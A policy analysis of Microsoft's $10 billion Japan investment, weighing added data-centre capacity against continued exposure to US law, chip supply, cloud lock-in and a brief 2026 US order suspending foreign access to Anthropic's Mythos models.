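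Scarce land and costly electricity, which AFP mentioned in April, also hold back construction. A new tax break may help with building costs. According to METI, a company that invests at least ¥3.5 billion and expects a return of at least 15 per cent could deduct from its taxes 7 per cent of the cost of equipment, or 4 per cent for buildings. The scheme covers almost every industry, so Microsoft's Japanese business could presumably apply.

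### Imported fuel

Smith addressed the risk to energy supplies during his April visit. "It's an uncertain world," he said (Munene, 2026, *Microsoft Plans $10 Billion Japan Investment for AI, Data Centers, and Cybersecurity*). He added that Microsoft would manage, and that such risks were one reason it built "such diversity in our supply chain wherever we can".

Munene did not name the original source, but it was most likely Smith's interview with Bloomberg and TBS. The same article quotes his remark about building on "clear demand and demand signals", which appears in nearly the same words in The Star's version of the Bloomberg story. Smith's answer is also rather general. A diverse supply chain can help Microsoft get chips and cooling equipment, but a data centre in Osaka has to run on the electricity western Japan can supply.

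Munene illustrated the risk with Japan's dependence on the Middle East for more than 90 per cent of its oil. That figure somewhat overstates the danger to data centres, because Japan generates far more electricity from gas and coal than from oil, and buys most of its gas outside the Middle East, with Australia the largest supplier. An oil crisis would still affect data centres, since many long-term gas contracts tie gas prices to oil prices. A 150-megawatt centre running at full power uses about 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each extra yen per kilowatt-hour would cost its owner about ¥1.3 billion a year.

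### Microsoft's worldwide shortage

Microsoft's Japanese customers also compete for capacity with its customers elsewhere. The company plans to expand its data centres from about 12 to more than 38 gigawatts by 2032, according to the Bloomberg report, which Holloway (2026) also relayed in *Microsoft plans 38 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032*. 李 adds that only about 2 of the present 12 gigawatts serve AI chips. Microsoft expects AI chips' share to rise to about a third by 2032, or nearly 13 gigawatts.

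Microsoft had already restricted new cloud subscriptions in important American and European regions because it lacked capacity, and some customers went to competitors. It had paused several data-centre projects in early 2025 because it feared building too much, and many of its executives later regretted the decision. Neither account of these events mentions similar restrictions in Japan. But when GPUs are scarce, Microsoft has to decide which country gets the next delivery, and its $10 billion pledge doesn't reserve a specific number of GPUs for Japan.

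The cost of a new American site gives a rough idea of how much capacity the pledge could buy. Microsoft is developing a region near Atlanta that is due to exceed 1 gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars in total. If a gigawatt costs $20 billion to $50 billion, the whole $10 billion would buy 200 to 500 megawatts, or about 1 to 2 per cent of Microsoft's planned worldwide growth. The real figure for Japan is probably lower, because the pledge also pays for training and security, and the Atlanta site is mainly for CPUs, which cost less than the latest AI chips.

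### What has Microsoft opened in Japan since April?

No new Microsoft region or data centre in Japan is known to have opened between April and early December 2026. Microsoft may well have added machines to its existing buildings, which it could do without an announcement. Japan East offers customers slightly more AI models than before, but this doesn't show how much new hardware the company installed.

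Microsoft has been more visibly active outside Japan. Hess (2026), in *Microsoft's AI buildout*, reported 88 new data centres across the company and more than $100 billion in Azure revenue for the fiscal year that ended in June. In September, Microsoft opened its fourth Indian cloud region, in Hyderabad, as part of a $20.5 billion commitment to India, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Launches Cloud Region in Hyderabad* (2026).

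Malaysia is a better guide to the usual pace. Microsoft announced a second Malaysian region, in Johor Bahru, in October 2025, and 13 months later Xinhua's *Microsoft expands Malaysia cloud infrastructure* (2026) still described it as yet to open. Only eight months had passed since the Japanese pledge, so the lack of an opening in Japan is not yet a sign of delay.

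## Does keeping data in Japan put it under Japanese control?

Keeping data in Japan gives Japanese authorities more power over it, but it does not keep American authorities out. If an Osaka hospital's records are on Azure machines in Japan West, Japanese police can serve a warrant at the data center. The United States can still reach the same records through Microsoft, because American courts can order an American company to hand over data it possesses or controls, even if the data is stored abroad.

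Microsoft has more or less conceded this. On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said that he couldn't, but that it had never happened. Microsoft's promises are stronger in France than in Japan, so the company could hardly give the Osaka hospital a better guarantee.

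Other foreign operators raise the same problem. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building them locally does not guarantee digital sovereignty if foreign entities run them. How much this matters to a particular customer depends on what American law allows and how much of the customer's data Microsoft controls.

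### American warrants

The CLOUD Act, the US law on data that American companies hold abroad, grew out of a dispute between Microsoft and the US government. In December 2013, a judge in New York issued a warrant for a customer's emails, which Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused to produce them, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that such warrants did not extend to data stored abroad. The Supreme Court was still considering the case when Congress changed the law by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018.

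The CLOUD Act's main change is section 2713, which requires providers of communication or remote computing services to preserve, back up or disclose customers' data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. American law defines remote computing as storage or processing for the public, which describes Azure well. Section 2713 appears in the legal texts accompanying the Nishimura Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Report by the “CLOUD Act Study Group”*.

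Under the CLOUD Act, American investigators would in practice need a warrant to read a discharge letter, and a judge would have to find probable cause that the letter contained evidence of a crime. They would need only a subpoena, which is easier to get, for less sensitive records showing who holds an account and when they used it.

Since 2017 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors to ask an organisation for its own data, where practical, before going to its cloud provider. This guidance protects an American hospital better than a Japanese one, because prosecutors can't simply send a subpoena to a hospital in Osaka. They could ask the Japanese government for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty, but serving a warrant on Microsoft would be quicker. CISTEC, a Japanese research centre on security trade controls, noted in a 2024 analysis of the CLOUD Act that the treaty process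 is slow.

The Act doesn't define "control". American courts usually ask whether a company has the legal right to obtain the data, and some also ask whether it can obtain it in practice. Microsoft therefore couldn't avoid a warrant just by putting the Osaka data centre in a Japanese subsidiary's name. Japanese providers aren't automatically exempt either, since American courts can have jurisdiction over a foreign company that does enough business in the United States.

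Microsoft can ask a court to cancel or narrow a warrant, for example because it covers too much data. It can also argue that obeying would break another country's law. The CLOUD Act created a special procedure for this argument, which gives the provider 14 days to object if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States. The procedure covers only the laws of countries that have a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States.

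In Japan's case, Microsoft would have to rely on older principles of international comity, under which courts consider other countries' laws and interests. It could have a respectable argument, because Japan's privacy law restricts the disclosure of patients' records, and lawyers generally read the law's exception for legally required disclosures as covering only those required by Japanese law. But American judges have often ordered companies to produce evidence despite a foreign prohibition, so the hospital can't count on Microsoft winning.

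### Does Japan have a CLOUD Act agreement?

Japan does not appear to have a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, and there is no clear evidence of formal negotiations as of December 2026. Britain signed the first such agreement in October 2019 (Galbraith, 2020, *United States and United Kingdom Sign the First Bilateral Agreement*). It took effect three years later, and Australia's did in 2024.

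A CLOUD Act agreement lets each country's investigators send orders directly to companies in the other. A foreign government must meet certain standards to qualify, according to CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*. With such an agreement, Osaka police investigating a serious crime could send a Japanese order straight to Microsoft in the United States. At present, they may have to ask the American authorities to obtain the data, a process described in Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026).

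Japanese lawyers have studied what an agreement might contain. The 2023 report of the CLOUD Act study group, published through the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, discusses how to protect Japanese nationals and which domestic laws would have to change. In *ガバメントアクセスに焦点を当てた DFFT の具体化に向けた有志国間連携の在り方* ("How like-minded countries could cooperate on government access"), two of the firm's lawyers, Fujii and Muromachi (藤井 and 室町, 2024), argue that such an agreement could help the police obtain evidence abroad while limiting what governments may demand.

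An agreement would help the hospital only to a limited extent. It would let Microsoft use the special procedure for challenging a warrant, and it could restrict the orders that American investigators sent under the agreement. Japan would also gain more access to data in the United States. But American investigators could still serve Microsoft with an ordinary American warrant for data in Osaka.

### Intelligence collection under section 702

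Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act separately allows American intelligence agencies to target foreigners who they reasonably believe are outside the United States, in order to collect foreign intelligence. They can't use it to target Americans or anyone they know to be in the United States. A special court approves the general rules and categories of collection for up to a year at a time, but not each target.

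Once the court approves the rules, the government can direct a communications or cloud company to help it in secret. The company can challenge the directive in the special court, but the hospital would probably never learn of it. Yahoo challenged directives under an earlier version of the law and lost in 2008.

Foreign intelligence information includes information about a foreign power that relates to American defence or foreign affairs. A Japanese trade negotiator's messages could qualify much more easily than a patient's discharge letter. The American government counted about 290,000 targets worldwide in 2024, so the average hospital patient has little reason to worry, though a ministry or defence contractor has considerably more.

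It is less clear whether section 702 reaches data that Microsoft keeps only in Japan. The law limits where the target may be but has no rule about where the company stores the data. But American officials usually describe section 702 as collection inside the United States with the help of American companies. Processing data in Japan may therefore help somewhat, by keeping requests off machines and cables in the United States, though it would be unwise to treat that as a legal guarantee.

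The future of section 702 was uncertain in 2026. It was due to expire in April, but Congress extended it first to 30 April (CBS News, *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*) and then to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). President Trump signed the second extension the day Congress approved it (White House, *Congressional Bill S. 4465 Signed into Law*, 2026). It is unclear what Congress did after that. Even if the section lapsed in June, collection would not necessarily have stopped at once, because authorisations already in force can run until they expire.

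### Microsoft's answers

Microsoft usually answers that it fights improper requests, and the Dublin case is good evidence that it sometimes does. The company fought for more than four years over one customer's emails and won in the appeals court. Its standard data protection terms, which also cover Japanese customers, commit it to try to send investigators to the customer first. If it still has to disclose data, the terms commit it to tell the customer unless the law forbids it.

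Microsoft's twice-yearly reports on government requests suggest that American warrants rarely lead it to disclose foreign business customers' content stored outside the United States. The reports are less informative about intelligence orders, because American law allows companies to give only broad ranges for how many they receive. Carniaux's statement that France had never had a problem is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since an employee in Paris might not know about a secret order.

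Microsoft has made firmer commitments in Europe, partly because European privacy law puts more pressure on it:

| Commitment | Does it apply in Japan? |
|---|---|
| Try to redirect requests and notify the customer | yes, under the standard terms |
| Challenge orders for personal data by all lawful means, and pay compensation for certain unlawful disclosures | only for data covered by European privacy law |
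| Go to court against an order to suspend cloud services | no, Microsoft made this promise to Europe |
| Let only staff living in the region control remote access | no equivalent promise is known |
| Let customers keep encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud | unclear, Microsoft introduced this as part of its European sovereign cloud |
| Let customers run Azure Local without a connection to Microsoft | yes |

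A Japanese carmaker with employees in Germany might get European protection for those employees' records but not for its engineers in Nagoya.

In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, written for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) examined the main sovereignty products of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, NVIDIA and OpenAI. They argued that when Microsoft and Amazon promise in Europe to contest orders and pay compensation, they implicitly admit that their products don't remove exposure to American jurisdiction. This is a fair inference, because a company wouldn't need to promise to fight orders it could never receive.

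### Who holds the keys?

Encryption could solve much of the problem if the hospital alone could decrypt its records, because a warrant served on Microsoft would then produce unreadable data. The CLOUD Act does not by itself require companies to be able to decrypt their customers' data.

But Microsoft normally manages the keys for data in Azure. The hospital can instead create its own key in a Microsoft service such as Azure Key Vault and later revoke it, which is especially useful if it wants to leave Azure and make its old files unreadable. The key offers less protection against a warrant, because Azure still uses it to open the files whenever the hospital's software needs them. An American court could presumably order Microsoft to use that access.

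Keeping the key on the hospital's own hardware is better. Meinhardt and colleagues write that Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers do this, so they can cut off access at any time and make the stored data unreadable to Microsoft. If Microsoft offered this in Japan, the hospital could protect old records that nobody was using.

The hospital also wants AI to write discharge letters, but an ordinary language model can't summarise an encrypted record. Software has to decrypt the record and put it in the memory of the machine that runs the model, where an administrator with enough access might be able to copy it. Similarly, companies can protect Office documents with a second key that Microsoft never holds, but then Microsoft 365 Copilot can't read them.

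### Three ways to run the hospital's AI

The consequences are easiest to compare for the three arrangements the hospital might use:

| | Microsoft's machines in Japan | Sakura's GPUs through Azure, as planned | Azure Local, disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data? | Microsoft | Sakura during inference, Microsoft for whatever stays in Azure | the hospital |
| Who holds the keys? | Microsoft, unless the hospital manages them | the companies haven't said | the hospital |
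| What could an American order to Microsoft reach? | stored records, requests, answers and logs | probably account and usage logs, perhaps requests and answers | billing and support records |

American legal demands fairly clearly cover data on Microsoft's own machines, because Microsoft owns the machines, runs the software and usually has some way to open the data. A regional deployment keeps inference in Japan, but Microsoft still controls the result. An ordinary warrant covers stored data, so a hospital using the service can reduce what Microsoft could later hand over if the software deletes each request after the model answers. The hospital would also have to make sure that Azure's safety monitoring doesn't keep a copy.

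Using Sakura's GPUs would be an improvement if Sakura, a Japanese company, held the only readable copy of the records, because a warrant served on Microsoft couldn't reach data that Microsoft has no right or ability to obtain. But under the plan the companies described in April, Azure would supply the application layer and management functions. If the doctor's request passes through Azure in readable form on its way to Sakura, Microsoft may hold a copy. If Microsoft's engineers can use the management software to open files on Sakura's machines, American prosecutors could also argue that Microsoft controls those files.

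France has a more thorough version of this arrangement, which Meinhardt and colleagues call a partner-operated cloud. Bleu, a joint venture between the French companies Orange and Capgemini, runs a cloud built with Azure's technology and manages administrative access itself. It is seeking France's highest cloud security qualification, SecNumCloud, which requires data to remain under European law.

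Meinhardt and colleagues describe partner-operated clouds as blocking requests under laws such as the CLOUD Act. That probably overstates the protection a little, because an American court would still ask what Microsoft could obtain through updates, support or any remaining access. But a partner that runs the whole service leaves Microsoft with much less to hand over than one that only provides GPUs. By this standard, the April plan for Sakura looks closer to an extension of Azure than to a Japanese version of Bleu, though the final design could differ.

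Putting Japanese staff in charge of a cloud that Microsoft still owned would not be enough either. Amazon has a similar arrangement in Europe. Its European Sovereign Cloud is physically separate from the rest of its network and only EU residents operate it, but Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues judged that this arrangement gives narrower protection than the partner-operated model.

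If a hospital runs Azure Local without a connection, Microsoft holds very little of its data. The hospital keeps the machines, the records and the keys, so investigators would have to ask Japan for help or find another way to get the data from the hospital. They could still obtain from Microsoft anything the hospital had sent it, such as an error report containing part of a patient's record.

In theory, an American court might order Microsoft to plant a weakness in a software update. That would be a much larger step than asking for data Microsoft already has. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to help unlock an iPhone, but withdrew before the courts settled whether it could force Apple to do so. An update to a disconnected system also has to pass through the hospital's staff, who can inspect it, although few hospitals could find a well-hidden weakness.

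Disconnection helps less if the customer itself is subject to American law. A Japanese carmaker with a factory in Ohio could receive a subpoena for its own documents, even if it stored them on its own premises in Nagoya and had never bought anything from Microsoft. Replacing Azure would prevent such a company's data from being obtained through Microsoft, but the company could still be ordered to hand it over.

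Meinhardt and colleagues advise governments against pursuing complete independence. They recommend keeping a choice of suppliers without giving up the best AI. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, a Stanford HAI article about the study, they describe sovereignty as "shaping and negotiating dependencies". IDC's analysts also advised against complete independence when they recommended "semi-sovereign AI".

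### Confidential computing

Confidential computing could let the hospital use somebody else's GPUs without letting the operator read its records. It protects data while a computer is using it, which ordinary encryption does not do. A processor creates a protected area called a trusted execution environment and encrypts the memory there, so an administrator of the surrounding system sees only unreadable data.

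Intel's version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a physical one). According to Intel's *インテル® Xeon® 6 プロセッサーのインテル® TDX Connect* ("Intel TDX Connect on Xeon 6 processors"), most existing programs need no changes to run this way. Sakura Internet has explained to developers that the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, can't read the protected memory. NVIDIA has a similar technology for GPUs.

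The hospital also needs to know that it is sending records to a real protected environment and not to a program that pretends to be one. It does this through attestation:

1. The processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key built in by its manufacturer.
2. The hospital's software checks that the signature belongs to a real chip and that the measurement matches the program it expected.
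3. If both are correct, the hospital sends the record, or the key to decrypt it. Otherwise, it sends nothing.

In June 2026 Sakura tested this with Acompany, a Japanese confidential-computing start-up. They ran inference on NVIDIA H200 GPUs in one of Sakura's Japanese data centres, with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's protection both on. The companies called it the first Japanese test of this combination, according to クラウド Watch's *さくらインターネットとAcompany、ソブリンAIの実現に向け国内データセンターのGPU環境を利用したAI処理の検証に成功* (2026) ("Sakura Internet and Acompany successfully test AI processing"). They kept the processing hidden from the data centre's operator. Acompany's slides, *Confidential Computing for Sovereign AI* (2026), report that the attestation also worked.

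If the hospital used such a system, Sakura's staff couldn't read a patient's record or the finished letter while it was in memory. They could still see that the hospital was using the machine, and probably when and how heavily. They could also switch it off. Acompany acknowledges this limit. It says technology solves confidentiality and protection against tampering, but describes availability as a matter of "choice", which seems to mean the choice of supplier.

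The hospital would still have to trust Intel and NVIDIA, both American companies, to design their chips properly and protect the signing keys. The processor and the GPU have separate protected environments, and Intel says customers would ordinarily need evidence from two services to check both, though it has worked with NVIDIA on a single service. The hospital would also have to trust the program inside the protected environment, since attestation can prove which program is running but not that it is safe. Encrypting the memory wouldn't stop that program from sending a copy of each letter to an outside log.

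Acompany is also too optimistic in calling the problem "already solved". In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to watch the connection between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys that Intel's attestation depends on and showed that an attacker could also undermine NVIDIA's protection. The attack requires physical access to the server, which outside hackers rarely have. But the data centre's operator has that access, and the hospital wants to keep the operator out. Confidential computing therefore makes spying harder and easier to detect, but it doesn't make it safe to use an untrustworthy operator.

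The effect on performance looks acceptable. In a separate test with NEC's language model cotomi, using AMD processors and NVIDIA's protection, Acompany found that the first part of an answer took at most about 10 per cent longer to appear. The technology is already in commercial use in Japan, where the telecommunications company KDDI uses Acompany's system to combine data on 40 million users with data from its business partners.

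Sakura and Acompany ran their test on Sakura's own service for renting physical GPU servers, so the result doesn't show whether the planned service with Azure will include the same protection. A warrant served on Microsoft might produce little beyond encrypted data and logs if the planned service had that protection, the hospital controlled the keys, and Microsoft's software stayed outside the protected environment.

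Microsoft also offers confidential computing on Azure, but availability varies by region. Acompany says one of Japan's gaps is that confidential virtual machines "aren't available in the Japan region", and it asks cloud companies to offer them there. It doesn't name the companies, and it has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells the technology to their Japanese competitors. The hospital should check Azure's current availability list for Japan East, especially for machines with GPUs.

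### Does Japanese law require local storage?

Japan's main privacy law, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, does not generally require anyone to store data in Japan. Under Article 28, a company or hospital usually needs a person's consent to transfer their personal data to another party abroad. It must first explain which country the data is going to, how that country protects privacy and what the recipient will do to protect the data.

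A sender can avoid asking for consent in two main ways. The first is to use a recipient in a country whose protection Japan's privacy regulator recognises as equivalent. The regulator recognises the European Union and Britain but not the United States. The second is to have the recipient maintain protections that match Japan's, usually through a contract or an international certification. The sender must then keep checking that the recipient follows those protections and that the foreign country's laws don't interfere with them.

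Using a foreign cloud doesn't always count as a transfer to another party. Under the regulator's guidance, it depends on whether the provider handles the personal data. If the provider agrees by contract not to handle the data and has suitable access controls, the hospital can store records on the provider's servers without meeting the requirements of Article 28. The hospital still has to keep the records secure, which includes learning about the legal system of the country where they will be stored.

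AI makes this distinction harder to apply. A model has to process the contents of a patient's record to write a letter, so the hospital needs to know what Microsoft does with each request before deciding that no transfer takes place. A regional deployment makes that easier to determine, but it leaves open how Microsoft would respond to an American warrant.

Hospitals face stricter rules than most companies. Government guidelines for firms that supply medical information systems expect the records and the systems that hold them to remain where Japanese authorities can enforce Japanese law. In practice, this is a strong reason to use servers in Japan. But a Microsoft data centre in Osaka can meet that requirement while Microsoft remains subject to American law.

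Japan would also find it difficult to introduce a general requirement to store data locally. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Japan Trade Agreements and Tariff Negotiations* (2026) notes that Japan and the United States have had limited trade deals since 2020, including one on digital trade. Under that agreement, neither country may require the other's companies to use computing facilities in its territory as a condition of doing business there. The agreement has a security exception and doesn't cover government purchasing, so Japan can require local storage for the Government Cloud.

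Even for its own data, the Japanese government doesn't necessarily want to exclude American providers. Crowell & Moring expects Japan's planned sovereign cloud for government data to create opportunities for American companies that already hold US government security authorisations. If one of them wins the contract, Japan could keep its most sensitive data at home and still have a supplier that is subject to American courts.

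## Does the investment reduce Japan's dependence on foreign technology?

Microsoft's investment makes Japan less dependent on computers in other countries, but not much less dependent on foreign companies. New computers near Tokyo or Osaka can keep working if an undersea cable breaks. They will still use American chips and Microsoft's software, and most of the AI models that customers want to run on them are also American. Any of these suppliers could stop serving Japan, either by choice or because its government ordered it to. Encryption can keep data such as an Osaka hospital's records secret, but it can't prevent a supplier from cutting off service.

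### Who could withdraw each layer?

The hospital's AI depends on six layers, and a cut-off would feel quite different at each one.

| Layer | Who could withdraw it? | What would happen first? | What could Japan use instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Japanese utilities, foreign fuel suppliers | shortages within weeks | stored fuel, nuclear and renewable power |
| Buildings | the owner, such as Microsoft | services move or stop, the building stays | Japanese companies' data centres, if they have room |
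| Chips | NVIDIA, its Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the US government | no new chips, old ones keep running | other American chips, later perhaps Japanese ones |
| Cloud software | Microsoft, by choice or under orders | customers lose access at once | Sakura's or SoftBank's cloud, after a long move |
| Models | the developer or its government | answers stop at once, unless the customer has a copy | another developer's model, or one that anyone can download |
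| Staff | Microsoft or its partner | faults take longer to fix | Japanese engineers who know the system |

Power and buildings are the safest parts of the investment. Japan's utilities usually store only two or three weeks' worth of liquefied natural gas, but a fuel shortage would be a national emergency, and the country has been preparing for one since the oil crises of the 1970s. If Microsoft left, its buildings and their grid connections would remain, and another company could take them over.

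Losing access to foreign chips would affect Japan gradually, because the GPUs already installed there would keep working. A hospital that relied on them would lose computing capacity over several years as machines failed. Japan also has some leverage, because Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chip factories use to print circuits. The American government has treated Japan as one of its safest customers. Its January 2025 rules on exporting AI chips, which it dropped four months later, put the fewest limits on Japan and 17 other partners. Japanese replacements are some way off. Rapidus, a state-backed chipmaker in Hokkaido, aims to begin mass production of advanced chips in fiscal 2027, but somebody would still have to design a chip good enough to replace NVIDIA's.

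A provider can suddenly cut off cloud software. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's services, and its employees lost their email. It did so even though India had not imposed the sanctions and Microsoft had data centres in India. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. METI had no example like this when it wrote its 2023 policy on cloud software. A Japanese hospital is much less likely to be cut off than a company with a Russian shareholder, but if it were, it would be just as unable to restore its services on the first day.

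Most of the people who run Japanese data centres live in Japan, so staff should be easier to replace. However, many large Japanese organisations need outside contractors to work on their systems. At a briefing on 2 June 2026, recorded in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), the finance minister said that even among American companies, only companies like Microsoft or Apple could test all their software in-house. Katayama doubted that many people believed Japanese financial institutions had written all their own code.

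### The American order of June 2026

Katayama was talking about software testing because Japan had just obtained a powerful AI model for it. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not release it to the public, fearing that attackers would use it to find software vulnerabilities. About 200 organisations in about 15 countries received access, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research (大和総研, 2026).

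Japan got access to Mythos with Washington's help. Adnkronos' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Katayama on 12 May of plans to give the Japanese government and companies access within two weeks. Access took three weeks, and the Jiji story *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* lists the government and several financial institutions among the new users. Katayama wouldn't tell reporters whether these included the country's three largest banks, because the deals were between private parties. She called Anthropic "a private company, at least in principle", even if the government was taking a leading role.

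On 9 June, Anthropic announced a successor, Mythos 5. It also released Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, to the public. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5.21 pm in Washington, early on Saturday morning in Japan. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

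*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim Minpyo, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit Anthropic's models. The letter gave no specific details, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The U.S. ban covered all foreigners, so it included the Japanese even though Japan was not the target.

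Japanese users lost Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days, as The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026) noted. It is less clear whether the banks, which had received Mythos Preview, lost access too. They should have kept it, because Anthropic said the order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But on 24 June Katayama described Mythos as "currently suspended", according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. She may have meant Mythos 5, or Anthropic may have paused the older model for foreign users too. Her remark is the best available evidence from Japan, and it suggests some interruption.

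The interruption probably did little immediate harm. On 16 June Katayama said that Japan was still setting up its testing environment, and that a suspension was "not necessarily a major issue" at that stage. She was more worried that attackers might have used Fable 5 during the three days when it was available to everyone. ABC Color's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026) reported that she asked the United States to explain the suspension. According to the Financial Services Agency's record, she said that if Washington controlled what information came out, Japan should be treated "on a most-favored basis". Tokyo did not dispute the United States' power to cut off the models.

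Japan also turned to other suppliers. It already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and on 24 June Katayama announced that Google would offer Japan's three largest banks CodeMender, its new security tool that finds vulnerabilities and writes patches for them. Katayama welcomed Google's data centres in Japan because banks would not need to send their source code abroad. Local data centres address the banks' worry about secrecy, but they would not have protected the banks from an order like the one Anthropic received, which depended on who was using the model. Japanese users would have lost Fable 5 even if Anthropic had run it in Osaka.

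The US government first relaxed the ban to let Anthropic supply some "trusted" US firms, the South China Morning Post reported on 27 June (*US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls a few days later, and Anthropic restored access to Mythos and Fable on 1 July (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026). By August, Japanese banks were working with both Google and Anthropic on their cyberdefences (Amari, *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense*, 2026).

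The episode lasted 19 days and affected only two new models. If the hospital had been using an older version of Claude to draft letters, its doctors wouldn't have noticed. A cut-off of every American model, or of Azure, would be far more damaging but also far less likely, because American companies would lose a large market and the alliance would suffer. But the order showed that Washington could take a model away from an ally within hours and without a detailed explanation. Using three American suppliers protects Japan against trouble at one of them, but not against a ban that covers all three.

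The Tokyo company Sakana AI saw an opportunity in the ban. Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, described its new product, Fugu, which coordinates several existing models to match Fable 5's benchmark results. This lets Sakana compete without paying to train a frontier model. If Sakana loses access to one model, Fugu should be able to send the work to the others. But if most of those models are American, a wider ban would leave Fugu with far fewer to use.

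### How the pledge could help

The best argument for Microsoft's plan is that it adds computing capacity inside Japan. If an earthquake or a hostile navy cut most of Japan's undersea cables, a hospital using a model hosted in Singapore would lose access to it. A model hosted in Microsoft's Japan East region might keep working, though parts of the control plane, such as sign-in, may depend on computers abroad. Even if the service failed, engineers could try to restore it using the working GPUs in Tokyo.

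More capacity in Japan also helps in an ordinary shortage. Suppose a Japanese robot maker needs 500 GPUs for a month, and Sakura and SoftBank have none free. If Microsoft has installed several thousand more in Japan, the robot maker can rent from Microsoft instead of competing with Sakura's other customers. This depends on Microsoft making the machines available to Japanese customers. A global deployment can process requests outside the customer's country, so foreign customers may use some of the capacity in Japan.

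Domestic operators could gain revenue and experience if they and Microsoft build the service they discussed in April. Sakura's sales were about ¥31 billion in the year to March 2025, so ¥3 billion a year from Azure customers would add roughly a tenth. The money could pay for more GPUs, and Sakura's engineers would learn what large companies expect from a cloud provider, which would be useful if Microsoft ever left. However, Sakura would be running GPUs, which it already knows how to do, while Microsoft would keep the application and management layers that METI fears Japan will no longer be able to build for itself.

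The investment also brings Japan closer to the United States, which is an ally and the country most able to cut off Japan's access to technology. Closer ties give Tokyo some influence, but they did not prevent an interruption in its access to the Mythos programme. Katayama's talks with Bessent got Japan into the programme early, but only ten days later an order suspended access, with no exception for allies. Katayama could ask Bessent directly when access would resume, and good relations probably helped Japan regain it.

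Microsoft's own reasons to keep serving Japan grow with the investment. If it spends $10 billion on buildings and machines there, leaving becomes expensive, and it has more reason to lobby Washington against any measure that would force it out. This gives Japan real protection against a commercial withdrawal. Anthropic's experience suggests the protection is much weaker against a government order, since Anthropic obeyed one the same day despite thinking it was a mistake.

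### How it could deepen dependence

Azure customers can change AI models fairly easily, but would find it fairly hard to move to another cloud provider. If the hospital loses one model in Foundry, it can choose another there, test it and perhaps be producing letters again within days. To leave Azure, it would have to move its records, rebuild the program that assembles each request, replace the sign-in system and retrain its staff. Each new tool the hospital builds on Azure adds to this work. So the more useful Microsoft's Japanese data centres become, the more Japan loses if Microsoft stops running them.

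The training programme adds to this dependence. Some of what the million engineers learn will be useful anywhere, such as how to divide a task among several AI agents. But the courses use Microsoft's own products, and engineers who know one system well tend to recommend it. It would help if Microsoft also taught them how to move an application to another cloud, though it is somewhat unlikely to pay for that.

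On 25 February 2026, about five weeks before Smith's visit, Japan's antitrust authority, the Japan Fair Trade Commission, inspected the offices of Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary. It suspected that Microsoft had unfairly made its software more expensive or difficult to use on rival clouds. If the hospital has bought licences for Windows Server, for example, Microsoft's terms may let it use them on Azure but require new ones on Amazon's cloud. The new licences could make moving more expensive than staying, even if Amazon's machines were cheaper.

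Britain's competition authority examined the same practice and concluded in July 2025 that Microsoft's licensing harmed competition from Amazon and Google. No finding by the Japanese commission is publicly known as of December 2026. This isn't unusual, since the commission took about 18 months after opening its investigation of Google's search agreements to issue an order in April 2025, and the Microsoft case is less than ten months old. An order against Microsoft would make switching cheaper, which is good for continuity. But the licensing terms apply specifically to Microsoft's largest rivals, so an order would mainly benefit Amazon and Google, giving Japan a better choice among American cloud providers.

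### The digital deficit

Japan pays foreign companies far more for digital services than it earns from them. Economists usually calculate this "digital deficit" from the official balance of payments by adding computer services, copyright fees and a category that includes online advertising. In 2024 it was about ¥6.7 trillion, more than the ¥5.9 trillion surplus that Japan earned from travel. A METI study group warned in 2025 that it could reach about ¥18 trillion by 2035, far above the ministry's earlier projection of ¥8 trillion for computer services in 2030. Because these categories include films, advertisements and business consulting, the deficit is a poor measure of how much Japan pays for cloud computing.

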